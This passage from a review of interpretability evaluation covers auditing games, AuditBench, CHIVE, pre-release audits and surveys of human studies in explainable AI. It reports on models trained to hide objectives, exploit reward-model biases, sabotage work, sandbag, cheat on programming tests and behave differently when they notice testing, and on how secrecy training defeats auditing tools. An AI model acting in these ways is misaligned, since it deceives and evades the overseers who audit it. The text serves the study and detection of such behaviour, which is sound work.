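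*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, objects that a better score need not mean better understanding. A method can reduce deception on a benchmark without showing how the model works, and a method that reveals something real about the model may score below a well-written prompt. Work that uses internals takes more resources than prompting but is judged by the same score, so only the research that scores best continues. The post's example is natural language autoencoders, an Anthropic method from May 2026 that trains a model to put activations into words. Its developers warn that the text may describe things that the activations do not contain. Such a method could still do well as a monitor, much like Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical highlights, which improve decisions without reflecting the model's reasoning.

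This objection is correct about what scores can show. But a claim of understanding also needs a test that it could fail, and MIB shows that such a test need not involve a practical task. A failed downstream test can also teach us about the model. For example, the probe's poor performance in French revealed that the "living room" feature was confined to English.

Another objection, raised in a comment under the same post, is that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. In reply to a similar hope, Marks argues that complete and exact interpretability may not be worth much more than the vague kind, so if the field is ever going to be useful, vague interpretability should be useful now. Neither side can prove its case in advance, but the comparison with Newton considers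 only a success and leaves out the many forgotten failures of research that had no early test.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the pragmatic approach but warns about Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop working once people aim for it. It cites work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being evaluated, in which simple steering brought out behaviour that more elaborate methods missed. A team that spent a year improving its score on one such task might drift away from the safety goal behind it. Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping some tasks unused until the end, replacing those that have become easy, and auditing the measures themselves, as Chanin did. He could check some of them only because he had built artificial data with known features. Nobody has an equivalent for a goal such as detecting deception in a future model. Exercises in which investigators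 look for a deliberately hidden behaviour come closer, because the organisers know what was hidden.

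## Testing interpretability tools in auditing exercises

In an auditing game, organisers train a behaviour into a model without telling investigators what it is, then score them on whether they find it. This resembles the audits that AI developers run before releasing a model, in which auditors look for harmful or unexpected behaviour without knowing what there is to find. In probing and steering benchmarks, by contrast, the researcher names the concept in advance, so a tool that helps in an auditing game has passed a test much closer to its intended use.

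The investigator may be a person or an AI agent. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote their definitions with people in mind, but some developers now use AI agents in their audits. Testing a tool with such an agent comes close to application-grounded evaluation, because the agent is the intended user in those audits. If researchers claim that the tool helps human auditors, the agent is only a simulated user, and they would have to check that its results predict those of people.

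### The hidden-objective game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the auditing game that later studies build on. Developers usually train language models partly with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a human judge. Reward models have biases, so they score some answers highly for bad reasons. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit these biases and hide that it did so. Four human teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. The teams used different techniques, which Barez and colleagues see as a way to compare how well the techniques work.

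Besides asking questions, an investigator without access to the model's internals can use a technique from the auditing game and make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. This requires control over the format of the text, which an ordinary chat window doesn't give. The investigator still can't read a concept that the model represents internally but never writes down.

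An exercise with four teams can show that the task is possible, but little else. Three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99% (95% confidence interval). If three teams have a tool and exactly one team is going to fail for unrelated reasons, there is a one in four chance that it will be the team without the tool. Even if every team with a tool succeeded and every team without it failed, an experiment would need at least four teams on each side for a two-sided p-value below 0.05. Teams also differ in skill, and no team can do the same exercise twice.

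Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an attempt to solve this problem by replacing the teams with an AI agent, which can start fresh any number of times. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one published example, it used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with it.

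The agent won the game in 13% of single attempts. One of its weaknesses was that it tended to fixate on early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that each investigation was better.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were key to its agent winning the auditing game. But the researchers had used the same game to develop the agent, so the result may not carry over to other models. Outside auditors would also often lack access to the training data.

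### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 56 variants of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions.

The researchers taught each of 14 behaviours in two ways, with example conversations or with 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. The resulting models often disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used only answers that concealed the behaviour, while KTO also penalised disclosures and made the models less likely to disclose it. These combinations produced 56 models.

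The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one other tool. It ended each run by writing ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Each set-up had 16 runs per target model, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
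|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs the target on them and returns the results. None of the three techniques was useful without the helper.

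Five tools used the model's internals. Two were forms of steering, and one used a sparse autoencoder. The other two were the logit lens, which reads the model's unfinished predictions from a middle layer, and an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and their secrecy from supervised fine-tuning, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models taught with conversations and given the same secrecy training, they made almost no difference. On the more secretive KTO models, they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 percentage points for models taught with documents and 3.8 for those taught with conversations.

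Part of this pattern may arise because Sheshadri and colleagues chose settings such as steering strength using 12 development models, all trained for secrecy through supervised fine-tuning. The tools might have done better on KTO models with settings chosen for those models, though an auditor of a real model can't know which settings suit it.

The comparison also favours the tools with a helper. An agent could give the helper a hint and receive up to 100 new responses on a suspicious topic. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle could only report on a fixed set of 50 general questions, so the agent couldn't use them on a conversation that looked odd. The results therefore show which of these versions helped most, but they don't show whether activations contain less useful information than text.

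The agent detected a hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features about regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask the right questions. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with either of two helper-based tools. Comparing the sparse autoencoder only with chat would have made it seem necessary for finding the bias.

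Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, and the agent is not penalised for making ten guesses instead of one. The success rate therefore doesn't measure whether an auditor can recognise a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute exercise that included harmless decoys. Its one team of investigators could not reliably tell the decoys from models trained to hide their abilities. An evaluator using AuditBench could run the agent on the Llama model before any hidden behaviour was trained into it, and count how often one of the ten guesses matches a hidden behaviour by luck.

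### Tools that work alone but don't help the investigator

Full investigations take a lot of resources, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool by itself. In one test, they gave its output to a language model in a single prompt and asked for ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In another, a language model that knew the behaviour judged whether each piece of output pointed towards it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the agent, a result the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. As in the experiments on human decisions, the simplified tasks were an unreliable guide to the real one.

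They suggest three reasons for the gap. The agent often didn't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could continue raw text, it never tried to. The agent without the helper succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the helper-based version found reliably.

Some tools distracted the agent. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as when it had chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. Models steered towards honesty often claimed to have faults they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

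The agent also failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder's results included features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding. Judging whether a feature fits a known answer is much easier than coming up with the answer, so a standalone test that supplies the answer will make a tool look more useful than it is.

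Longer training can also make a tool less useful for audits. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested natural language autoencoders, which put a model's activations into words, on three auditing tasks: revealing knowledge the model hadn't stated, telling whether a hint had misled it, and catching it inventing something without saying so. Scores on all three tasks improved early in training, but extended training could lower some of them. Developers therefore need auditing tasks to decide when to stop training.

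### Behaviours that nobody planted

Training a model narrowly on one behaviour may leave traces that are easy to find. In a model trained to keep a secret word, for instance, the word may be active internally even though it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator can find it by looking for concepts unrelated to the conversation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Would this change your answer?* that natural behaviours usually lack this kind of clue, because their cause is already in the prompt.

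A procedure called CHIVE tests interpretability tools on natural behaviours. An AI agent looks through a model's answers to real users for something unexpected, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. The original names had apparently caused the model to misinterpret the code.

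Each such experiment becomes a test question. A second agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that an edit would change the behaviour. The right answer is "yes" if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was at most 15. One version of this agent sees only the conversation, and the others can also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

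None of the three tools improved the predictions for either target model. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and when Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool. The tools' output sometimes changed the predictor's answer, but the useful changes and the misleading ones cancelled out. The output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever described one as causing the other. The natural language autoencoder's output did so for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

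This task is counterfactual simulation by an AI, which is simpler than a full audit. The predictor judges a hypothesis it is given, whereas an auditor has to come up with one. The predictor also can't intervene on the model, because steering would come close to running the experiment whose result it is supposed to predict. Nobody knows how well these results can be predicted from the conversation and activations, and a strong predictor may get most of the achievable accuracy from the conversation alone.

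Supporters of interpretability tools often say the tools are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which investigators then check in other ways. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested a hypothesis. One concerned a model that answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In all four, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to dismiss this use, but they suggest an easy control, which is to ask a language model for hypotheses without the tool and check whether the tool's hypothesis is among them.

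### Interpretability in pre-release audits

Not all the auditing methods that developers report using involve interpretability. Anthropic used automated auditing agents for the system cards of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the documents that report how it tested these models. The agents held conversations with the models to look for behaviours such as scheming and self-preservation. Their findings are evidence for automated testing in general rather than for interpretability tools.

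In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the model behaved differently when it noticed signs that it was being tested, which made the safety results hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues report that the researchers used interpretability tools to find a steering direction that suppressed this awareness, then observed the model's behaviour without it. Conversation alone could not have done this, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

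According to Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, the system cards for Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Mythos 5 (June 2026) apply interpretability tools to questions with no known answer, such as whether a model has unspoken thoughts about being tested, reasons about its grader, or has negative emotions it doesn't express. They add that the cards hedge most of these examples because nobody can check them. The hedging is appropriate, since the tools have failed to beat a simple baseline on questions that researchers can check.

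Running a model with and without steering shows how steering changes its behaviour, but not whether auditors reach better conclusions with the tool. The change in behaviour could also be a side effect of steering, much as the honesty steering in AuditBench produced false confessions. Steering with the same strength in a random direction would help rule this out. To measure how much the tool helps, auditors would have to examine the same models with and without it and compare what they find. AuditBench and CHIVE make this comparison, but neither does so in an audit of a model about to be released.

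Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, show how developers could test a whole audit. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher who normally helps run such audits had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. Someone guessing at random would do this one time in 32, or one time in ten if they knew there were three saboteurs.

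The agent's scores and report revealed only one of the three. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but it was lost when the agent averaged and summarised thousands of them. The researcher found it by reading the conversations that scored highest for concerning behaviour, so his success isn't evidence for interpretability tools. The models also made no effort to hide their sabotage. A repeat with more secretive models could compare auditors who have interpretability tools with auditors who have only the conversations.

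This exercise also shows why AI investigators may be poor substitutes for human auditors. A researcher noticed evidence that the agent had collected but failed to use. Anthropic reports that its agents lose track during long investigations in ways that people wouldn't, and cautions against drawing confident conclusions about which tools would help human auditors. A good tool can look useless because a weak agent ignores it, or essential because the agent needs help that a skilled person wouldn't. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that helper models may matter less as agents improve, so their ranking of tools may change.

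Most of this evidence comes from a small group of people. Samuel Marks, the lead author of the hidden-objective game, is also an author of AuditBench, the CHIVE study, the saboteur test, the UK exercise and the replication of the game, and many of his co-authors work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. Researchers who test their own tools have reasons to try harder with them than with the alternatives. But some results go against that interest. Karvonen helped create activation oracles, and his three co-authors on the CHIVE study helped create natural language autoencoders, yet they reported no benefit from either. The AuditBench models, training data and agent are public, as is the open-source replication of the hidden-objective model, so researchers elsewhere can test the same claims with their own tools.

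## Counting how published papers evaluate explanations

In reviews published since 2022, the reported share of papers that test explanations on people is 0.7%, 11% or 22%, depending on the review. The figures differ mostly because the researchers included different papers and looked for studies with people in different ways.

### How researchers make a count

Researchers search for papers on the topic, screen out the irrelevant ones, record how each remaining paper tested its explanations, and calculate the share that used each kind of test. Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words such as "explaining", "explanation" and "interpretable". They found 606 papers and discarded 112 workshop papers, tutorials and similar items. Of the remaining 494 papers, 361 introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining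 a model, and 312 of those introduced a new method.

About 69 of the 312 papers, or 22%, reported a study with people. Some quantitative test was included in 58%, while 33% offered only anecdotes, meaning a few examples that look reasonable. From 2016 to 2020, the share that reported a study with people stayed near 20%, and the share with only anecdotes fell.

The choice of denominator can halve the result. The same 69 papers make up 19% of the 361, 14% of the 494 and 11% of the 606, assuming none of the discarded papers ran a study with people. Dividing by 312 makes sense if the question is how researchers test a new method when they first publish it.

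The way papers are found, read and classified also affects the count. A title search misses papers that mention explanations only in the abstract. Nauta and colleagues read the main text of each paper but not the appendices, so they would have missed any study reported only in an appendix. Reviewers also have to decide what counts as a test with people. For example, a paper that compares its explanations with annotations people made earlier uses human data, but nobody in the test sees the explanations.

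### The main counts

Miller and colleagues scanned 23 papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI and found that none had tested its work with people. With so few papers, the true rate of such testing could be as high as about 15% (95% confidence interval). Wells and Bednarz found no user testing in 17 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

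Both results appear in a much larger review by Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from about a decade. A narrower search for phrases about human testing left 253. They read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest had tested explanations with people.

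Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed 617 papers from three machine learning conferences (NeurIPS and ICML in 2023 and 2024, ICLR in 2024 and 2025). They used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. According to the model's answers, 11% of the papers included a user study and 56% claimed to test faithfulness.

| Count | Papers | Where they came from | Tested with people |
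|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 23 | One workshop in 2017 | 0% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 | Explainable reinforcement learning | 32% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 | Twelve conferences, 2014 to 2020 | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 | Three machine learning conferences | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 | Scopus, about ten years | 0.7% |

### Why 0.7% is too low

To find studies with people, Suh and colleagues used a narrower search that required the word "human", "user" or a close variant, followed almost immediately by a word such as "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list does not include "study" or "participants", so the phrase "we ran a user study with 200 participants" would not match. Neither would "we evaluated it with users", because the words are in the wrong order.

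The researchers then divided the 128 studies they found by all 18,254 papers, most of which they had not checked for studies with people. If the true rate were 20%, there would be about 3,650 such studies, and the search would have missed about 3,500 of them.

Other reviews confirm that it missed many. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, searched with terms that included "user study" and found 220 papers up to July 2022, 84 of them from 2021 alone. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* found 97 in just nine conferences over five years. These reviews used broader definitions; Peters and Carman, for example, included any study that asked people about explanations of automated decisions, even if it did not test a new method. Still, 128 is too low to be a believable total for the whole field over a decade.

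Suh and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They point out that even if their search had missed nine out of ten studies, the rate would be only 7%. But the search could have missed a larger share, and the rate would reach 20% if it had found only about one study in 28.

The denominator is also a problem, because the broad search matches any paper with a phrase such as "transparent AI" in its title or abstract, which can include policy articles and papers that apply an existing method to new data. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that some scientific papers use explanations to make discoveries that experts can check directly, but consider such cases rare.

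The 0.7% is therefore best read as a lower bound. Reading a random sample of the 18,254 papers in full would give a better estimate. A sample of 300 would be expected to include about 60 studies with people if the true rate were 20%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, but only about two if the true rate were 0.7%.

### Why 11% and 22% differ

The two reviews covered different conferences, so the difference between their figures may not mean that studies with people became half as common between 2020 and 2024. Nauta and colleagues included conferences on language, computer vision, data mining and web search, while Moshkovitz and colleagues concentrated on general machine learning.

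When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same procedure to 2025 papers from two of the other conferences, CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language processing), about 19% and 20% of the papers had user studies. These figures are rough. The published percentages fit 5 of 26 papers and 11 of 56, but the appendix describes 79 and 108 papers. Still, both percentages are close to the older 22%, so the mix of conferences could explain most of the gap.

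Using a language model adds uncertainty. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them (88%). With so small a sample, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The 25 answers were also spread over 20 questions, so they probably checked the question about user studies only once or twice.

This matters because user studies are uncommon. Even if no paper had one, a model that wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of papers would produce a reported rate of 12%. An error rate that high seems unlikely for such a simple question, and the reported rate was between 9% and 11% for every conference and year. Checking 50 answers to this one question would have been a stronger safeguard.

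### How many studies involve experts or real applications

Application-grounded studies are harder to count, because a reviewer has to record who took part and what they did. Nauta and colleagues report that 23% of the papers with a user study involved domain experts, and they class these as application-grounded. That is about 16 papers, or 5% of the 312. The true share could be lower if some experts did only a simplified task, or higher if some lay participants were the system's intended users.

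Experts seem to be rarest in quantitative studies, which are best suited to measuring effects. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (McAreavey, Liu and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the data from Peters and Carman's review. Of 126 quantitative studies, 110 used lay people and only six used experts alone. Of the 27 qualitative studies, which rely on interviews and similar methods, 19 used only experts. "Experts" here includes people with programming or machine learning backgrounds, so fewer than six of the quantitative studies may have used only domain experts such as doctors or lawyers.

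Reviews of particular fields give only partial answers:

- In medicine, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 116 groups of participants, of which nine had knowledge of both the medical subject and machine learning. The studies averaged 34.5 participants. Patients rarely took part, and only three studies looked at how people who had experienced a condition used explanations.
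- In human-computer interaction, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) found that 35 of 121 studies, or 29%, involved domain experts. But only 57 studies reported participants' knowledge of the domain at all. Fewer than 100 people took part in 81 of the studies.
- *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (2024) gives a higher figure, 46.7% of publications, but this may include experts whom researchers consulted while designing the interface.
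- In language processing, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, observe that researchers rarely do application-grounded evaluation, but they don't give a number. There appears to be no count for this field.

These reviews mostly start from papers that already have user studies, so their percentages can't be compared with the 5%. They also describe who took part more often than what the participants did, so a radiologist who rates a heatmap and one who diagnoses patients with its help would both count as domain experts. Suh and colleagues leave the split between experts and students to future work.

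### Problems with the samples

A study with people can still be too weak to support the paper's claim. Among the 128 papers with human testing, Suh and colleagues found 13 that did not say how many people took part and three that gave only an approximate number. Many papers did not describe the participants' expertise, education, workplace or relationship to the researchers. The relationship matters because a colleague who knows which method the team invented has a reason to praise it.

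Many of the papers used college students to test tools meant for pilots, doctors or cybersecurity experts. Others used two or three domain experts. Some only asked participants whether they thought a method was explainable. Others compared a method's explanations with clearly worse ones, such as explanations with grammatical errors or faulty logic, a test almost any method would pass.

Peters and Carman found that 194 of the 220 papers they reviewed (88%) did not justify their sample size. Some small studies, such as a pilot to find out whether anyone understands a display, don't need a justification, but only 11 papers described their research as preliminary or exploratory. Papers that justified their sample size tended to have larger samples.

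They also found that 150 papers, or 68%, drew conclusions about people in general, as in "People prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations." Papers with broader conclusions did not have larger samples. A single sweeping sentence in the abstract, results, discussion or conclusion was enough to put a paper in this group. That is a strict rule, but readers often see only the abstract.

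Samples in user studies can be unrepresentative as well as small. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters, 2024) reviewed more than 200 user studies and found that most sampled only Western populations, although psychologists have found that people in different cultures explain things differently. A study of a thousand American crowdworkers gives a precise estimate for that group, but its results may not apply to clinicians in Kenya.

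*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that inconsistent results across studies may come partly from differences in what participants know. It recommends reporting participants' knowledge of the domain, AI and data analysis, with evidence such as years of experience. Most studies that measure knowledge rely on participants' own ratings.

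### Why researchers rarely test in real applications

The most common explanation is that user studies take a lot of time and resources. McAreavey and colleagues make this point, and their own study shows what a realistic one can involve. They built a heating application that learned which temperatures people preferred at different energy prices, installed valves on radiators in ten households, and followed 18 people for seven weeks. During that time, they simulated attacks on the system to see whether its explanations helped people notice them.

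The participants made little use of the explanations, although some used them to diagnose attacks. A short online study might have missed this lack of interest.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also suggest that machine learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slow and expensive, but describe their evidence as anecdotal. None of these reviews measured how much cost affects researchers' decisions. An online study can cost a few hundred dollars, so cost better explains the shortage of realistic studies than the shortage of user studies overall.

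Access to experts is another obstacle, as it was in the fraud study. Suh and colleagues think it may explain why they saw so many papers with two or three experts, since people who are not already working on the tool are especially hard to recruit.

Realistic studies may also be less useful for the researchers' own goals. Madsen and colleagues suggest that application-grounded evaluation is rare partly because it is specific to one application. A paper that introduces a general method has to persuade readers that the method works on many models and datasets, and a successful trial in one hospital is weak evidence for that.

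Publishing norms probably matter too. Papers at CVPR and ACL include user studies about twice as often as papers at the three machine learning conferences, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that such studies are more common in human-computer interaction. In their sample, 77% of papers proposed a new method. Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to treat evaluation design as a contribution in its own right instead of as supporting material for a method.

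Nauta and colleagues and Suh and colleagues both found papers that claimed a model needed no evaluation because it was interpretable by design. Other researchers assumed that an explanation must be clear because it was short or written in ordinary language. Some researchers skip tests with people even when they know about the criticism. Of the 11 papers in Suh and colleagues' set that cited Miller's review, five had no such test.

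Other researchers avoid user studies on principle. Nauta and colleagues report objections that crowdsourcing platforms are largely unregulated and pay badly, and that user study results are rarely replicable. Despite these objections, a paper that claims to help people should test that claim with users.

### What 34 users of these methods reported

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. The team called the participants researchers and practitioners, but 71% worked in academia and only 18% in industry. Participants could choose more than one answer when asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct.

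| How they checked correctness | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| Did not check, but the explanations matched their expectations | 14.7% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Did not check and were not sure | 8.8% |

Only four of the 34 people (11.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 27%) ran a user study, although half of the 34 had intended their explanations for domain experts outside machine learning. This share may understate how often people tested whether explanations were useful, because the question was about correctness. The most common answer was comparison with expert knowledge, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

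The survey supports a reason for the shortage largely unrelated to money. Asked about difficulties, 44.1% of respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same share had trouble explaining the results to end users. Respondents more often chose a method because it was easy to implement (52.9%) or popular (47.1%) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4%).

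About three quarters of respondents said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found the methods useful may have been more willing to answer. They also cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

### Counting tests and rerunning them

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked their language model only what each paper claimed, because they did not trust it to judge scientific merit. The 56% of papers that claim to test faithfulness may therefore include some whose tests are bad or whose results nobody could reproduce, and someone has to rerun the work to identify them.

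In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that evaluates mechanistic interpretability research. It reads the report, runs the code, tries to reproduce the results, and checks whether the findings hold for new data or models. They tested it on 30 research projects and compared its verdicts with those of human experts who used the same checklists.

More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that the results did not support. In one project, the report gave a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit, but three reruns gave about 0.72, a difference of more than 8%. The original calculation had used only some of the examples, and a reader of the report could not have known that the correlation depended on which ones were included.

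These failure rates do not describe published papers in general. AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects. A project failed an item if it failed that item in any of three runs, and many failures had ordinary causes such as missing software packages. The human experts were three of the researchers, and one of them judged each project.

The agent found 67 of the 87 failures the experts had identified, and 51 they had missed. Its agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45% when it could read the files but not run the code, or could read only the report. This is a reason not to judge an experiment's quality from its description alone, whether the reader is a person or a language model.

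Rerunning research is much slower than counting papers. The experts took an average of 2.2 hours per project, so checking all 617 papers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' review at that speed would take about 1,360 hours. Rerunning research is also better suited to automatic metrics than to studies with people. If researchers share the data from a user study, code can reproduce the analysis, but checking whether new participants would behave the same way requires recruiting them.

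### Questions to ask about a paper's evaluation

The counts can't show whether a particular paper's evidence is adequate, and some papers don't need a study with people. These questions help a reader decide:

- What does the paper claim, and who is supposed to benefit? "Helps trust" is too vague to test. "Helps loan officers catch wrong rejections" names a user and a result.
- Could the evaluation have shown that the claim was false? A few attractive examples could not.
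- If the claim is about people, did people use the explanations to do something, or did they only give opinions?
- Who took part, how did the researchers recruit them, and did they know whose method they were judging?
- What did the comparison group see? If it saw a competing explanation, would anybody really use that one?
- Why did the researchers choose that number of participants, and how small an effect could they have detected?
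- If the claim is about the model, did the paper test faithfulness, and against what baseline?
- Do the conclusions in the abstract apply only to the kinds of people, tasks and models in the study?
- Are the code, data and study materials available, and has anyone outside the team obtained the same result?
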